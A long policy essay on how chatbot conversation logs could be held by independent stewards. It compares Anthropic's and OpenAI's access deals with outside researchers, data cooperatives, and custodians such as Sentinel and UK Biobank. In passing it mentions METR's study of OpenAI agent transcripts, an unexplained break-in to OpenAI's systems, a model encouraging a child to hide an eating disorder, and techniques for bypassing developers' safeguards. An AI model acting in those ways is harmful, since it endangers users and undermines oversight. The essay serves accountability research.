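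The reviews also put outsiders at a disadvantage. Anthropic's own researchers can spend weeks testing and refining a question on real Claude conversations. The outside teams could not, because every attempt would have needed another privacy review. They had to refine their questions on WildChat, where conversations tend to be more casual and creative than Claude's.

A steward with its own trained staff could reduce this problem. The staff could try several versions of a question inside the secure system, check them against a few raw conversations and send the researchers only the final results. The privacy review would then need to cover only what left the system.

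Anthropic has invited other researchers to apply, but has not decided how many studies it can support.

### Capture under the 2018 and 2026 terms

| Route of capture | Social Science One | Anthropic's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the data | Facebook decided what it could legally share and when | Anthropic chose the products and disclosed what it had left out |
| Shaping the questions | Facebook had to agree to the topic; academics chose the projects | Researchers wrote the questions; Anthropic chose the researchers and checked the final wording |
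| Reviewing the findings | No approval by Facebook before publication | Review on four grounds |
| Controlling money or ownership | Foundations paid the researchers; Facebook paid to prepare the data | Anthropic paid for every run |

On paper, Facebook gave up more control than Anthropic did. Any qualified academic could apply to Social Science One, and neither Facebook nor the foundations chose the winners. Anthropic picked groups it already knew, without an independent intermediary.

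In practice, Anthropic's partners were better off than the researchers who worked with Facebook, because they got the promised data within months. Anthropic also told them which customers it had left out and gave a reason for each redaction. It released the same results to the public, so anyone can reanalyse them, while Facebook's dataset was open only to approved researchers. But nobody outside Anthropic could check that the sample was complete, so a mistake like Facebook's could also have gone unnoticed in 2026.

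Two of Anthropic's grounds for review, confidentiality and accuracy, could also cause problems in a study less favorable to the company. A company might call an embarrassing fact confidential, or treat a disagreement about interpretation as a question of accuracy. Anthropic let its Societal Impacts team, which does this kind of research itself, make the final decision about which data to share. That is better than leaving the decision to the publicity department, but the team still works for Anthropic. The company's description of the contracts mentions no outside arbitrator.

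Contracts cannot remove subtler kinds of influence. Heiss and Freiling warn that getting data from a company, or working closely with its staff, can make researchers feel indebted to it. They cite a review of research on sugary drinks, in which most industry-sponsored studies found no effect on weight or diabetes, while nearly all the independent ones found a link. Nutrition researchers who distrust a company's study can collect their own data, but only Anthropic has Claude's logs. Anthropic put METR in touch with its economics team, which was working on a similar question, and says both groups' work improved as a result. That may well be true, but groups that compare notes are also less likely to reach independent conclusions.

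A better arrangement could combine the strengths of both projects. An independent committee would choose the researchers and studies, as Social Science One did, and the developer would agree in advance to run a fixed number of studies a year. The contract would set a delivery date for each study, and the developer would pay a penalty if it missed the date.

### METR's terms at OpenAI

METR had much deeper access when it investigated OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. The records came from a test, so OpenAI did not have to protect customers' private conversations. Most of its restrictions concerned its own confidential information.

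OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit but later allowed more time, which let the researchers correct a misreading. The agents' messages often contained the word "PHASEONE", which the researchers took to be a stage of a project. They learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent. A steward limited to a single short visit could easily publish such a mistake.

METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, and METR had to paraphrase the others it used. Besides requiring redactions, OpenAI commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

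Any steward could copy METR's practice of stating whether the redactions removed anything important. If a developer insisted on cutting a major finding, the public would at least know that something was missing. But investigators can only say this about material they have seen. OpenAI had excluded a later break-in to its own systems, and METR did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident or planned to prevent another.

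According to The Decoder, METR had urged AI companies in July to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. This would make outside scrutiny more regular, but companies could still choose the investigators. METR was also one of Anthropic's three partners that year. If companies admit only groups they already trust, a few organisations will conduct most investigations, and each will have relationships with several companies to protect.

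### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Just over a month after METR published its report, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that an internal investigation had found they mishandled sensitive information, some of which may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

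A week later, OpenAI said publicly that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and called this a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what the researchers had done. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, also gives the researchers' account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI models easy to monitor. According to a letter from the three, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its short-term interests.

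Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. The researchers may have broken a reasonable rule, because a company that gives investigators access still has secrets to protect. There is no public evidence that OpenAI dismissed them because of METR's findings, or that it has since restricted METR's access.

Even so, the dispute could make future investigations harder. METR relied on OpenAI's employees to answer questions and find data. Employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outsiders may answer only the exact question asked. Former Meta employees said that Meta's researchers answered questions this way. The three researchers fear that the way OpenAI handled their dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety, though it is too early to know whether they are right.

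Wagner's experience at Meta led him to call for legal protection for employees who share data or explain how their company works. A steward could write some of this protection into its contract with a developer. The contract would name the employees who answer the steward's questions and define what they must keep secret. It would also bar the developer from punishing them for honest answers and let an outside arbitrator decide whether an employee had broken the rules.

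## Cooperatives and trusts run by the people who contribute data

Chatbot users can share their own conversations without a developer's invitation. If enough of them did this through a body they governed, no company could pick the researchers or read the findings first. Nobody appears to have audited a chatbot this way yet, but gig drivers, patients and people in a small English port have tried to govern other kinds of data together. Several of these projects ran short of money or never held any data.

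### Driver's Seat

Companies such as Uber and Lyft hold detailed records of every trip, while drivers see only fragments, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Gig workers find solidarity through data*. Driver's Seat Cooperative, founded in the United States in 2019, tried to correct this with an app. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, one of its funders, drivers checked at the start of a shift which companies were paying best in their area, and the app then connected to their accounts, with their permission, and recorded their hours, miles and pay. Driver's Seat therefore did not need a contract with Uber.

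The drivers' cooperative was a limited cooperative association under Colorado law, so drivers had to hold at least 51% of the board seats and receive at least 51% of any profits. Anyone who used the app could become a member and stand for the board. The board decided what data to sell, and a member who disagreed could only withdraw consent.

The cooperative's app was free. Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021) reported that the cooperative sold aggregate data to municipalities, and DRK Foundation's *Driver’s Seat* adds that it also planned to sell to state governments. In 2021 data sales were its only revenue, though foundations also supported it.

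The sales do not seem to have been enough to sustain Driver's Seat. The cooperative's entry in the Platform Co-op Directory, last updated in March 2024, says it is in a phase of "reflection and introspection" and lists its challenges as finding funding and competing for market share. The entry also lists ten members, who may be a core team rather than everyone who used the app. Driver's Seat may have stopped work, though it does not appear to have announced that it has closed.

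Its market was probably always small. New York and Chicago require ride-hailing companies to report their trips, and a city with complete records has little reason to buy a sample from volunteers.

### MIDATA

MIDATA, a Swiss health data cooperative, has lasted much longer and was still posting news in May 2026. Its *About us* page describes a nonprofit founded in 2015 that runs a data platform and acts as a trustee for data collection. Its software came from ETH Zurich and Bern University of Applied Sciences.

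People open a MIDATA account, store their health data in encrypted form, and decide study by study whether to share it. They can also join the cooperative, which cost a one-time fee of 40 Swiss francs in 2021, and vote at its general assembly. An elected ethics board reviews researchers' requests. Research groups and companies can connect their own apps to the platform, so MIDATA does not have to build a product for every study. In 2021, its funding seemed to come mainly from grants and private investment.

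MIDATA has shown that members can run a data steward for more than ten years. It is harder to tell how much data they have contributed, because MIDATA's home page, *My Data*, gives no membership total. BioAlps' *SPHN releases clinical data from 800000 patients* reports that by December 2025 Swiss university hospitals had prepared a research dataset on more than 800,000 patients who had consented to the reuse of their data. The hospitals were already seeing these patients and holding their records, whereas a cooperative has to find its members one at a time. A chatbot cooperative would be at the same disadvantage compared with a developer.

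In February 2026, Zoë Hitzig cited MIDATA in the *New York Times* as a model for putting AI users' data under independent control. MIDATA's study-by-study consent would suit people who use chatbots for both work and private troubles, since they could share only their work conversations. But each study would then have a different sample. If most members agreed to a study of coding and one in twenty agreed to a study of self-harm, the cooperative would have less data on self-harm, where outside evidence matters most.

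### Salus Coop and LunaDNA

Salus Coop, in Catalonia, also set out to let people control their health data. It grew out of a study, Ideas for Change's *SALUS.COOP* (2016), which the Mobile World Capital Barcelona Foundation supported. In evidence to Spain's Congress, one of the cooperative's promoters said it wanted citizens to donate genetic, clinical and lifestyle data to a wider range of research groups than had access at the time (Salus Coop (2020)). By then, members of the public had assessed more than 8,000 scenarios for donating data, and Salus Coop used the results to write a standard licence.

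The licence may be Salus Coop's most useful product. A chatbot cooperative could test its terms in the same way before asking anyone to contribute conversations. There is less evidence of progress beyond the licence. Datasphere Initiative's *Salus Coop* lists a planned group of donors for Covid research, but Salus Coop's *Citizen data cooperative for health research*, a set of slides apparently from May 2024, still gives the objective as exploring a citizen-run model. It is unclear how many people joined, whether researchers received any data, and whether the cooperative is still active.

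The American company LunaDNA launched at the end of 2017 as a "community-owned" database where people could share their genetic information for research, keep ownership of it and earn a return through a cryptocurrency, according to Global Genes' *LunaDNA Shutting Down* (2024). It connected groups of patients with drug companies such as Biogen (Endpoints News' *LunaDNA, a connector of patients and pharmaceuticals, to shutter* (2024)). LunaDNA raised $6.6 million, according to ChainCatcher's *Blockchain genomics company LunaDNA will cease operations on January 31*.

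In September 2022, LunaDNA told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that its expenses had exceeded its revenue and that it had no cash or liquid assets at the end of June. It stayed open for nineteen months after that June, until 31 January 2024, so someone else was presumably paying its bills.

Contributors gain little from owning part of a database that loses money. A financial stake also gives them a reason to favour the highest bidder, which for chatbot logs could well be an AI developer.

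### The three Cambridge pilots

The Data Trusts Initiative, based in the University of Cambridge's computer science department, tried to build working examples of Delacroix and Lawrence's "bottom-up" trust. Gardner (2022) announced the first two pilots that March, one in the Devon fishing town of Brixham and the other for a Scottish study of pregnancy and childhood. *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (University of Cambridge, 2023) lists a third, the General Practice Data Trust, for records held by English family doctors.

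The Brixham pilot was meant to give residents more power over how others share and use their data. The company behind it appears to be Prospect Brixham, which Companies House's *PROSPECT BRIXHAM CIC* lists as a community interest company incorporated in July 2022. Such a company must use its assets for the community's benefit, but it is not a trust. According to Endole's *Prospect Brixham Cic*, it filed dormant accounts for the period to the end of 2023. A year later it had about £20,800 in the bank and owed the same amount.

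People may have done work even though the accounts were dormant, because another partner may have held the grant. Prospect Brixham also continued after the pilot ended. The University of Plymouth's *Stories of Us* names it as a partner in a 2026 project that helps communities use data to influence local decisions. It is unclear whether Prospect Brixham has ever held residents' data.

Lawyers at the University of Warwick worked with researchers in Edinburgh whose study, Born in Scotland, was following pregnant women and their babies. They aimed to build a pilot data trust (University of Warwick, *About the Project*), and in 2023 they produced an animation to explain the idea (University of Warwick, *Research outputs*). In February 2025 they were still recruiting up to 15 participants for a focus group, and one of the questions was whether people would trust a data trust with their health data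 (University of Edinburgh, *Participant Information Sheet*, 2025). The funding ended that year. *Data Trusts for Health Research* (Bell, 2025) lists findings on participants' preferences, on whether trustees should become a profession and on how to involve children, but it lists no working trust.

**General Practice Data Trust.** In May 2021, the English health service announced a new system for collecting patients' records from their doctors unless the patients opted out. More than a million people opted out within a month, and the health service postponed the system. In *Unlocking the promise of UK health data*, Redhead, Bowden and colleagues (2024) examined why people opted out and whether a data trust would change their minds. They say they did not aim to set up a working trust, but they recommend a charitable incorporated organisation, a type of charity that can own property and sign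 contracts in its own name.

Redhead and colleagues also found a practical obstacle. Each doctors' practice controls its own patients' records, so a trust would have to persuade many practices, which would probably disagree about how to respond. A chatbot cooperative would have an easier task because a few developers hold most of the conversations.

None of the three pilots seems to have adopted a trust in the strict legal sense, but it can be done. Digital Jersey's *Jersey Data Trusts* (2023) describes a pilot called LifeCycle as the first data trust to use a legally valid trust structure. No one had committed to provide data to the Cambridge pilots. They did useful research instead, as the Open Data Institute's pilots had done three years earlier.

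| Steward | Legal form | Members and data | Income | Status | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's Seat | Colorado limited cooperative association | Drivers' hours, miles and pay; ten members listed in 2024 | Sales to local government; foundations | Unclear, possibly inactive | Few buyers |
| MIDATA | Swiss nonprofit cooperative | Health data; no published total found | Grants, investment and joining fees | Operating in 2026 | University technology and outside funding |
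| Salus Coop | Citizens' cooperative | Unclear | Institutional support | Unclear | No known steady source of data or money |
| LunaDNA | Company that offered contributors a stake | Genetic and health data | Investors; drug research | Closed in January 2024 | Costs exceeded revenue |
| Brixham | Community interest company, apparently | None known | Pilot grant | Company still active | No known supply of data |
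| Born in Scotland | None adopted | None; the separate birth study held the data | Pilot grant | Funding ended in 2025 | Remained a research project |
| General Practice Data Trust | None adopted; charity proposed | None | Pilot grant | Study finished | Never meant to operate |

### Who agrees to take part

People often approve of sharing data in principle and then decline when someone asks for theirs. Redhead and colleagues surveyed 184 patients and 86 doctors, then held interviews and two focus groups. They found that patients were willing to share their records but did not trust the existing system, where their only form of control was to refuse. Patients also could not see how the health service and its patients would benefit from what researchers or companies learned. Participants preferred a trust with an altruistic purpose that returned the benefits to the health service.

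These findings are only suggestive, because the participants were not a representative sample. The patients were recruited through social media, the local press and personal contacts, and the focus groups through a patients' charity's newsletter, so many participants knew a lot about health care. None of them were asked about chatbots, but chatbot users could easily have the same worry, that a company would profit from their private conversations while they got nothing.

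The million opt-outs are better evidence because they record what people did. They also show that a small share of people can stop a programme. England had about 60 million registered patients, so fewer than 2% opted out in that month. The same share of a chatbot's 500 million users would be more than 8 million people. Chatbot users are in a weaker position, however, because a government has to worry about voters, some doctors had advised all their patients to opt out, and a developer would hardly notice losing 2% of its training conversations.

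Response rates can be much higher when a trusted institution contacts people directly. Researchers on the Early Life Cohort Feasibility Study used British birth records to choose which families with a baby aged nine or ten months to invite, and families were free to refuse. The study had a 49% response rate and recruited 1,933 families, according to IJPDS's *How do members of the public feel about their personal data*.

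A chatbot cooperative has no list of users to sample from, but it could ask the developer to send its invitation to a random sample of them, which would also show how many people declined. This would ask less of the developer than handing over logs, and some of the cooperative's members could watch for the invitation to check that it had been sent. Half of those invited might still not join. In that case, if 10% of those who joined had asked a chatbot about self-harm, the figure for everyone invited could be anywhere from 5% to 55%. It would probably be much nearer to 10%, but the cooperative could not prove that from the sample alone.

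### What a chatbot users' cooperative could collect

Suppose 100,000 people who use a chatbot with 500 million users form a cooperative. Rutgers University's panel of 73,852 people suggests that a cooperative of this size is realistic, although joining a panel takes less effort than running an organisation. Members would download their chat histories or, where the law allows, authorise the cooperative to request them.

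A cooperative with 100,000 members could study about 5.2 million conversations a year if its members used AI as often as the adults in the Rutgers archive, who averaged about 52 conversations each. A failure that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations would appear about 52 times, if it affected members as often as everyone else. Grouping all the conversations by topic would cost roughly $2,500 at the price given in Anthropic's *Clio* paper.

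But the cooperative would have only 0.02% of the users, or one in 5,000. This small share matters most when the same thing happens to many people at once, for example when a faulty update makes the chatbot give dangerous advice about one drug. The table shows how likely the cooperative would be to include any affected users if its members were a random sample of all users.

| Users affected | Expected number of members affected | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two |
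|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 18% | 2% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 63% | 26% |
| 15,000 | 3 | 95% | 80% |
| 50,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

One case might look like an accident, so the cooperative would often need a second case before anyone looked for a pattern. Any two given users have only a 1 in 25 million chance of both being members, so links between particular accounts would be almost impossible to find.

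#### Why more members would not fix the bias

As with other donated archives, recruiting more volunteers would not correct the bias caused by who chooses to join. Suppose 10% of all users turn to the chatbot for emotional support, and they are a fifth less likely than others to join. They would make up 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.90), or 8.2%, of the cooperative whatever its size, an error of 1.8 percentage points.

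A random sample of *n* users would have a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ *n*), which is 1.8 percentage points when *n* is about 270. For this question, data from 100,000 volunteers who were only slightly unusual would therefore be about as accurate as data from 270 users chosen at random. A developer that let an auditor examine a few hundred accounts could offer better evidence than the whole cooperative, provided the accounts really were chosen at random.

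Giving more weight to the kinds of people the cooperative had too few of would reduce the error only if members use chatbots in the same ways as similar people who don't join. The weighting fails if people don't join because of what their conversations contain.

#### Records that members do not have

A member's history would omit chats the member had deleted, and perhaps temporary ones. The cooperative could not see other users' records or business traffic. It would also lack the developer's internal risk flags, so it could find a conversation about suicide but could not tell whether the developer's software had flagged it. A European member might demand the flags as personal data. The developer would probably reply that disclosing them would help people evade its safeguards, and the member might have to go to court.

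Exports also leave the cooperative dependent on the company that produces them. openSNP, a public archive launched in 2011, let people share their genetic data, much of it from consumer tests. Its co-founder closed it in April 2025 and deleted everything. One reason, according to CyberInsider's *OpenSNP to shut down and delete all user submitted DNA data* (2025), was that the bankruptcy of 23andMe, a large testing company, severely limited the archive's future usefulness. Even a solvent AI developer could cause similar trouble by changing the format of its downloads every few months or leaving out the name of the model that wrote each reply.

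### What members gain by governing the data

Despite these gaps, a cooperative would have evidence that a developer could not block it from using. One authentic transcript is enough to prove that a model can encourage a child to hide an eating disorder from her parents. With the member's consent, the cooperative could publish that transcript, ask her what happened next, and search two years of her conversations for earlier signs. A researcher who receives only aggregate data from a developer cannot do any of these things.

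Small cooperatives could be especially good at comparing AI conversations with information the developer lacks. *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?* (Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews and a workshop with cooperative leaders and other experts, favours many small groups with particular needs over one large platform. Five thousand people with epilepsy, for example, could compare a chatbot's advice with their own prescriptions. The developer has far more conversations about epilepsy but does not know which users have the condition or what their doctors told them.

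Because one person's data often reveal something about others, Nicole and colleagues want people to decide together how to use the data. This is a good argument for letting members set common rules, such as a ban on publishing anything that identifies a relative. But the relative, who may never have used a chatbot, has no vote, so a cooperative would need someone to speak for outsiders, perhaps through reserved seats on its ethics board.

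Members can also close the archive if it becomes dangerous. openSNP's founder cited the rise of authoritarian governments as another reason for deleting its data (404 Media's *Open Source Genetic Database Shuts Down to Protect Users From 'Authoritarian Governments'* (2025)). He could not delete copies that other people had already downloaded. A cooperative that let researchers analyse conversations only on its own computers could delete them more completely, although nobody could then recheck its findings. It might keep the code and aggregate results for that purpose.

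Funding is harder to arrange. At MIDATA's old price, 100,000 joining fees would bring in 4 million francs. That could pay a small staff for a few years, but it would not recur. An annual fee would provide steadier income but would drive away poorer users and make the sample less representative. Grants are probably the best source, as they seem to have been for MIDATA. The cooperative could take money from foundations without giving them votes, and could refuse money from developers.

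One member, one vote also protects a cooperative less when few members vote. Suppose only 2% of the 100,000 members vote in a board election. A developer could outvote those 2,000 by getting 2,001 of its employees and friends to join, which would cost about 80,000 francs at the same price. The cooperative could bar developers' staff from voting and make new members wait a year before their first election. It could also require a high turnout and the ethics board's agreement to sell the archive or change its purpose.

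## Custodians of safety and health data

Most of the trusts and cooperatives described so far ran short of data or money, but a few larger custodians have had both for years. In the United States, airlines pool their flight records, health insurers answer the drug regulator's questions, and stockbrokers report their customers' orders to a shared database. In Britain, half a million volunteers have given their health data to a charity. All these custodians have had to settle who may see sensitive records and who pays to look after them, though none handles chatbot conversations.

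### ASIAS: airlines that share their mistakes

Modern airliners continuously record their speed, altitude, engine settings and other data. Many airlines download these records after ordinary flights to look for signs of safety problems, and they invite pilots to report their own errors. But an airline that finds several steep descents into one airport can't tell from its own data whether its pilots are at fault or the approach is badly designed.

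In October 2007, the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a programme to combine safety records, according to ASIAS's *About*. NBAA (2019), the trade association for business aviation, reports that in April 2019 the programme's members included 47 airlines and 88 operators of business aircraft, along with universities, manufacturers and repair firms. MITRE, the non-profit that holds the airlines' data, has since counted more than 165 partners from general aviation, which includes business flying and flight schools.

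Few airlines would hand over evidence of their own mistakes if the FAA could fine them for it. FAA rules therefore bar the agency from using routine flight data to punish an airline or its staff, except for crimes and deliberate acts. Pilots who report an honest mistake get similar protection.

MITRE removes identifying details from the airlines' data and releases only combined results, so an airline can compare its own rate of unstable approaches with the average but can't see a rival's. The FAA pays for the programme, and NBAA describes confidentiality and non-punitive reporting as its foundational values.

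A board of FAA and industry members directs how MITRE uses the data. According to ASIAS, the United States Aerospace Safety Team, another joint group, deliberates on each analysis. Airlines therefore help decide which questions about airlines the data may be used to study.

One early study examined cockpit warnings that an aircraft seemed to be heading for high ground. Crews were getting these warnings over the hills of northern California as they approached airports around San Francisco Bay. The pooled records showed that crews from different airlines were getting them in the same places while following controllers' instructions, so the remedy was to change the routes and altitudes rather than retrain the pilots. An airline with only its own records might have blamed its pilots. Aviation Week's *What ASIAS Has Wrought* credits the programme with 19 safety enhancements.

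The confidentiality that attracts airlines also limits what others can learn. In 2013, six years after the launch, even the FAA's own inspectors had only limited access to the system. Passengers cannot use it to find out which airline has the most unstable approaches. A similarly confidential body for AI developers could look for spam networks that use several companies' models, or for a technique that bypasses every developer's safeguards, but it could not tell the public which chatbot most often encourages self-harm.

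Small members gain the most from pooling data. NBAA's *Safety Data Sharing* says that many aircraft operators don't generate enough data to understand their own risks. A small AI developer would be in the same position. But ChatGPT alone produces thousands of examples of a one-in-100,000 failure every day, so OpenAI would need a different reason to join.

HiLo, a non-profit shipping organisation, shows that companies can also start pooling safety data without a regulator. Its name refers to high-impact, low-frequency accidents, such as engine-room fires. Shell, Maersk and Lloyd's Register helped develop it. Shipping companies send HiLo their internal reports of small failures, and it estimates how these could combine into a serious accident. Each company learns the main risks in its own fleet and how they compare with those of the group. But HiLo works for the companies that supply the reports,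 so it is a better model for a shared safety adviser than for an auditor.

### Sentinel: how the FDA queries records it does not hold

In 2004, Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because of evidence that it caused heart attacks, and critics faulted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for not acting sooner. A 2007 law ordered the FDA to build a system that could search for such dangers in the health data of 25 million people by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012. But Abbott notes in *The Sentinel Initiative as a Knowledge Commons* that Congress provided no money for the system and did not require insurers or hospitals to share their data.

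The FDA had to persuade the organisations with the records to take part, so it held a long series of public meetings and asked what would make them join or leave. The researcher who led Kaiser Permanente's part in the project told Abbott that a central database would have been a nonstarter. The FDA therefore left nearly all the records with the organisations. The Center for Humane Technology's proposal for chatbot logs borrows this feature.

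#### From a question to an answer

A medical journal described a baby whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with nadolol, a type of drug called a beta-blocker. One case could have been a coincidence, so the FDA turned to Sentinel. A query like this goes through five steps:

1. The FDA designs a study. In this case it wanted to know how many children took beta-blockers, what for, and how often they then had low blood sugar.
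2. The Sentinel Operations Center, which Harvard Pilgrim runs under contract, turns the design into a program and sends it to the insurers and health systems that have relevant data.
3. Each of these "data partners" runs the program behind its own firewall. It has already converted a copy of its records into a common format, so that the same program works everywhere.
4. The partner returns its results, usually as totals and always without names or other direct identifiers.
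5. The center combines the totals and reports to the FDA, usually without revealing which partner supplied which figures.

The FDA considered the results alongside other evidence and approved new beta-blocker warnings about low blood sugar in children, according to Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025).

Most of the work happens before anyone queries the data. Whenever a partner refreshes its data, it runs software that checks more than 900 features, then deals with any errors. Using a single program also prevents insurers from applying their own definitions of low blood sugar, whereas each AI developer still chooses its own definition of work.

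A partner could still omit some patients, but it would have little reason to. The study concerns another company's drug, so an insurer loses nothing if the drug turns out to be dangerous. Richard Platt, who led the Operations Center, told Abbott he could not recall a partner delaying a query when it had relevant data.

#### Why the FDA uses it

Under drug law, the FDA must decide that Sentinel's main system and the usual reports of side effects are not good enough before it can order a drug company to carry out certain safety studies on an approved drug. Drug companies therefore benefit when Sentinel works well. In talks with the FDA, they said they expected Sentinel to replace more of the studies they would otherwise have to do.

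Between 2022 and 2024, the FDA advanced 86 studies through Sentinel. The studies contributed to one product withdrawal and four label changes, and after 17 of them the FDA decided it did not need to act. The organisation that runs Sentinel produced these figures with the FDA, but outsiders can check much of the work. The FDA publishes the results of every analysis in the main system, so neither drug companies nor insurers can suppress them. It also publishes the code for analyses that test whether a drug is linked to a harm.

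The FDA often cannot use Sentinel to answer a safety question. In the same three years, it found the main system inadequate for 134 safety concerns, many of them about pregnancy. Outside pregnancy, the most common reason was missing clinical detail, such as laboratory results, which affected 60 concerns. Only three involved too few patients. Insurance claims cover a huge number of people but were designed for paying bills. A log steward could have the same problem, because even a billion conversations would not show whether people followed the advice they got.

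Sentinel can also search for harms that nobody has thought to ask about. The software compares rates of many diagnoses after people take a drug and flags any that look unusually high. By the end of 2024, the FDA had investigated alerts from two of these searches and closed both without a full evaluation. The FDA still does these searches routinely, because missing a danger that could kill people would be worse than spending some staff time on a false alarm.

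#### Cost and control

Harvard Pilgrim's first contract, a five-year pilot that began in 2009, was worth $120 million. A later five-year contract was worth up to $220 million, according to Harvard Medical School. The current contract, which began in March 2026, is worth up to $31.7 million over 18 months, according to HigherGov (2026), a site that tracks federal contracts. That is about $21 million a year, or 15 cents for each of the roughly 139 million people whose new records Sentinel is receiving.

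The partners' share only roughly covers their costs. None of Abbott's interviewees thought money was the motive. They mentioned wanting to improve drug safety, and Platt said organisations felt they couldn't be left behind. He described Sentinel as "15 percent technical and 85 percent governance."

Partners also got limits on how the FDA could use their data. The FDA promised to study safety and avoid the more contentious question of which treatments work best. Abbott notes that the same data could otherwise reveal which hospitals had the most complications. The Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies* prohibits reusing data from one Sentinel project in another without the express permission of each partner involved. Academics cannot query the system directly, but a separate programme, IMEDS, accepts questions from universities, companies and non-profits.

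This arrangement may soon change. In March 2026 the FDA asked companies for information about a possible "Sentinel 3.0", in which one contractor would license health data from many sources and connect them to a government-owned platform. The request was only market research, and some data might stay where they are. But the platform would serve as a repository, so records could start to leave the organisations that joined on the understanding that they would keep their data.

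### UK Biobank and the data on sale in China

UK Biobank, a charitable company, recruited about 500,000 people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010 and still follows their health. Its board includes representatives of the charities and public bodies that fund it, such as Wellcome and the Medical Research Council. Volunteers can leave the study but don't elect the board.

Researchers anywhere in the world, at universities or companies, can apply to use UK Biobank's data for health research in the public interest. When it opened to researchers in 2012, it let them download data without names or addresses. They signed an agreement to use the data only for the approved project and to delete them afterwards. In 2024, UK Biobank moved almost everyone to an online platform where they could analyse the data but were allowed to take away only their results. It did not check the contents of the files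 they took.

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. According to UK Biobank's inquiry report (2026), staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned the organisation. Most offered help with analysis or figures that were already public, but three appeared to offer individual volunteers' records, and one of these advertised records for all 500,000 volunteers.

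UK Biobank traced the three listings to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, the hospitals blamed people who were not registered on the project and had used a colleague's account. UK Biobank could not verify these explanations. It believes nobody bought the data from the listings, although a contractor it hired obtained what appeared to be a set of individual records. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank banned the researchers and institutions involved.

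UK Biobank also closed the platform to all researchers. In June, it said the platform would stay closed until a person or software could check the files that researchers wanted to take out. In 2025, it had agreed with the government and the health service not to put family doctors' records on the platform until such a check was in place, but the volunteers' other data were already there.

UK Biobank's volunteers were among the last to hear of the incident. The full board did not learn of it for a week, and the public announcement to volunteers came on 23 April, when a minister told Parliament. The inquiry concluded that contacting volunteers had taken too long. It was an internal inquiry with some outside members and an independent risk adviser, and its chair also leads UK Biobank's audit and risk committee. It interviewed two volunteers, both suggested by UK Biobank's head of participant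 engagement.

*UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science*, a commentary from May, argues that the breach shows vetting institutions and researchers is not enough. A log steward that gave thousands of approved researchers access to conversations would have the same weakness. Closing the platform doesn't protect the copies that researchers downloaded for more than a decade before the rules changed. UK Biobank is now trying to get researchers to delete the data they no longer need and to audit whether they have.

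An earlier dispute involved recipients who had followed the rules. In 2023, the Observer reported that insurance-sector companies had received UK Biobank data for approved projects, although the public had heard during recruitment that insurers would not get access. UK Biobank replied that its promise concerned identifiable information about individuals. Few volunteers are likely to have had the distinction between identifiable and other data in mind when they signed up. The founders of a log steward could avoid this kind of argument by naming, before anyone contributes, the uses they will never allow, such as setting insurance prices or training a rival model.

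UK Biobank has survived so far, and in June it reported that few volunteers had asked to withdraw. Its large, unusually rich collection would take decades to replace, and its funders have strong reason to help it recover. A new steward with a year's worth of chat logs might not survive a similar setback.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail: a compulsory log run by exchanges

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. Investigators needed months to piece together what had happened, because each exchange and broker had its own records. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single log of every order, change, cancellation and trade in American shares and options.

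CAT was built to find patterns that no single company can see. Someone might place fake orders through one broker to move a price, then profit by trading through another, so that each broker sees only half of the scheme. In CAT, a customer has the same code at every broker, so an investigator can connect the two halves. A steward would need something similar, perhaps a code based on a phone number or payment card, to catch the fifty spam accounts that were split between two AI companies.

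Contributing is compulsory, and brokers get no immunity for it, because the log is meant to help catch people who break the rules. The SEC left the running of the log to the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises brokers, and they use it in their own policing of the markets. Most of the exchanges are also businesses that compete with some of the brokers who have to report.

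#### The fight over money

By 2025 the log's annual budget was around $250 million, several times the SEC's original estimate. In 2023, the SEC approved a plan to recover the cost through fees. The large trading firm Citadel Securities and a trade group challenged the plan in court.

They won in July 2025. Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model?* explains that the court objected that the exchanges could pass all their costs on to brokers while keeping control of the budget. The court also found that the SEC had relied on an outdated economic analysis. The exchanges had little reason to limit spending if other companies paid. A similar problem could arise if the largest AI developers ran a shared steward and charged its costs to their smaller competitors or to business customers.

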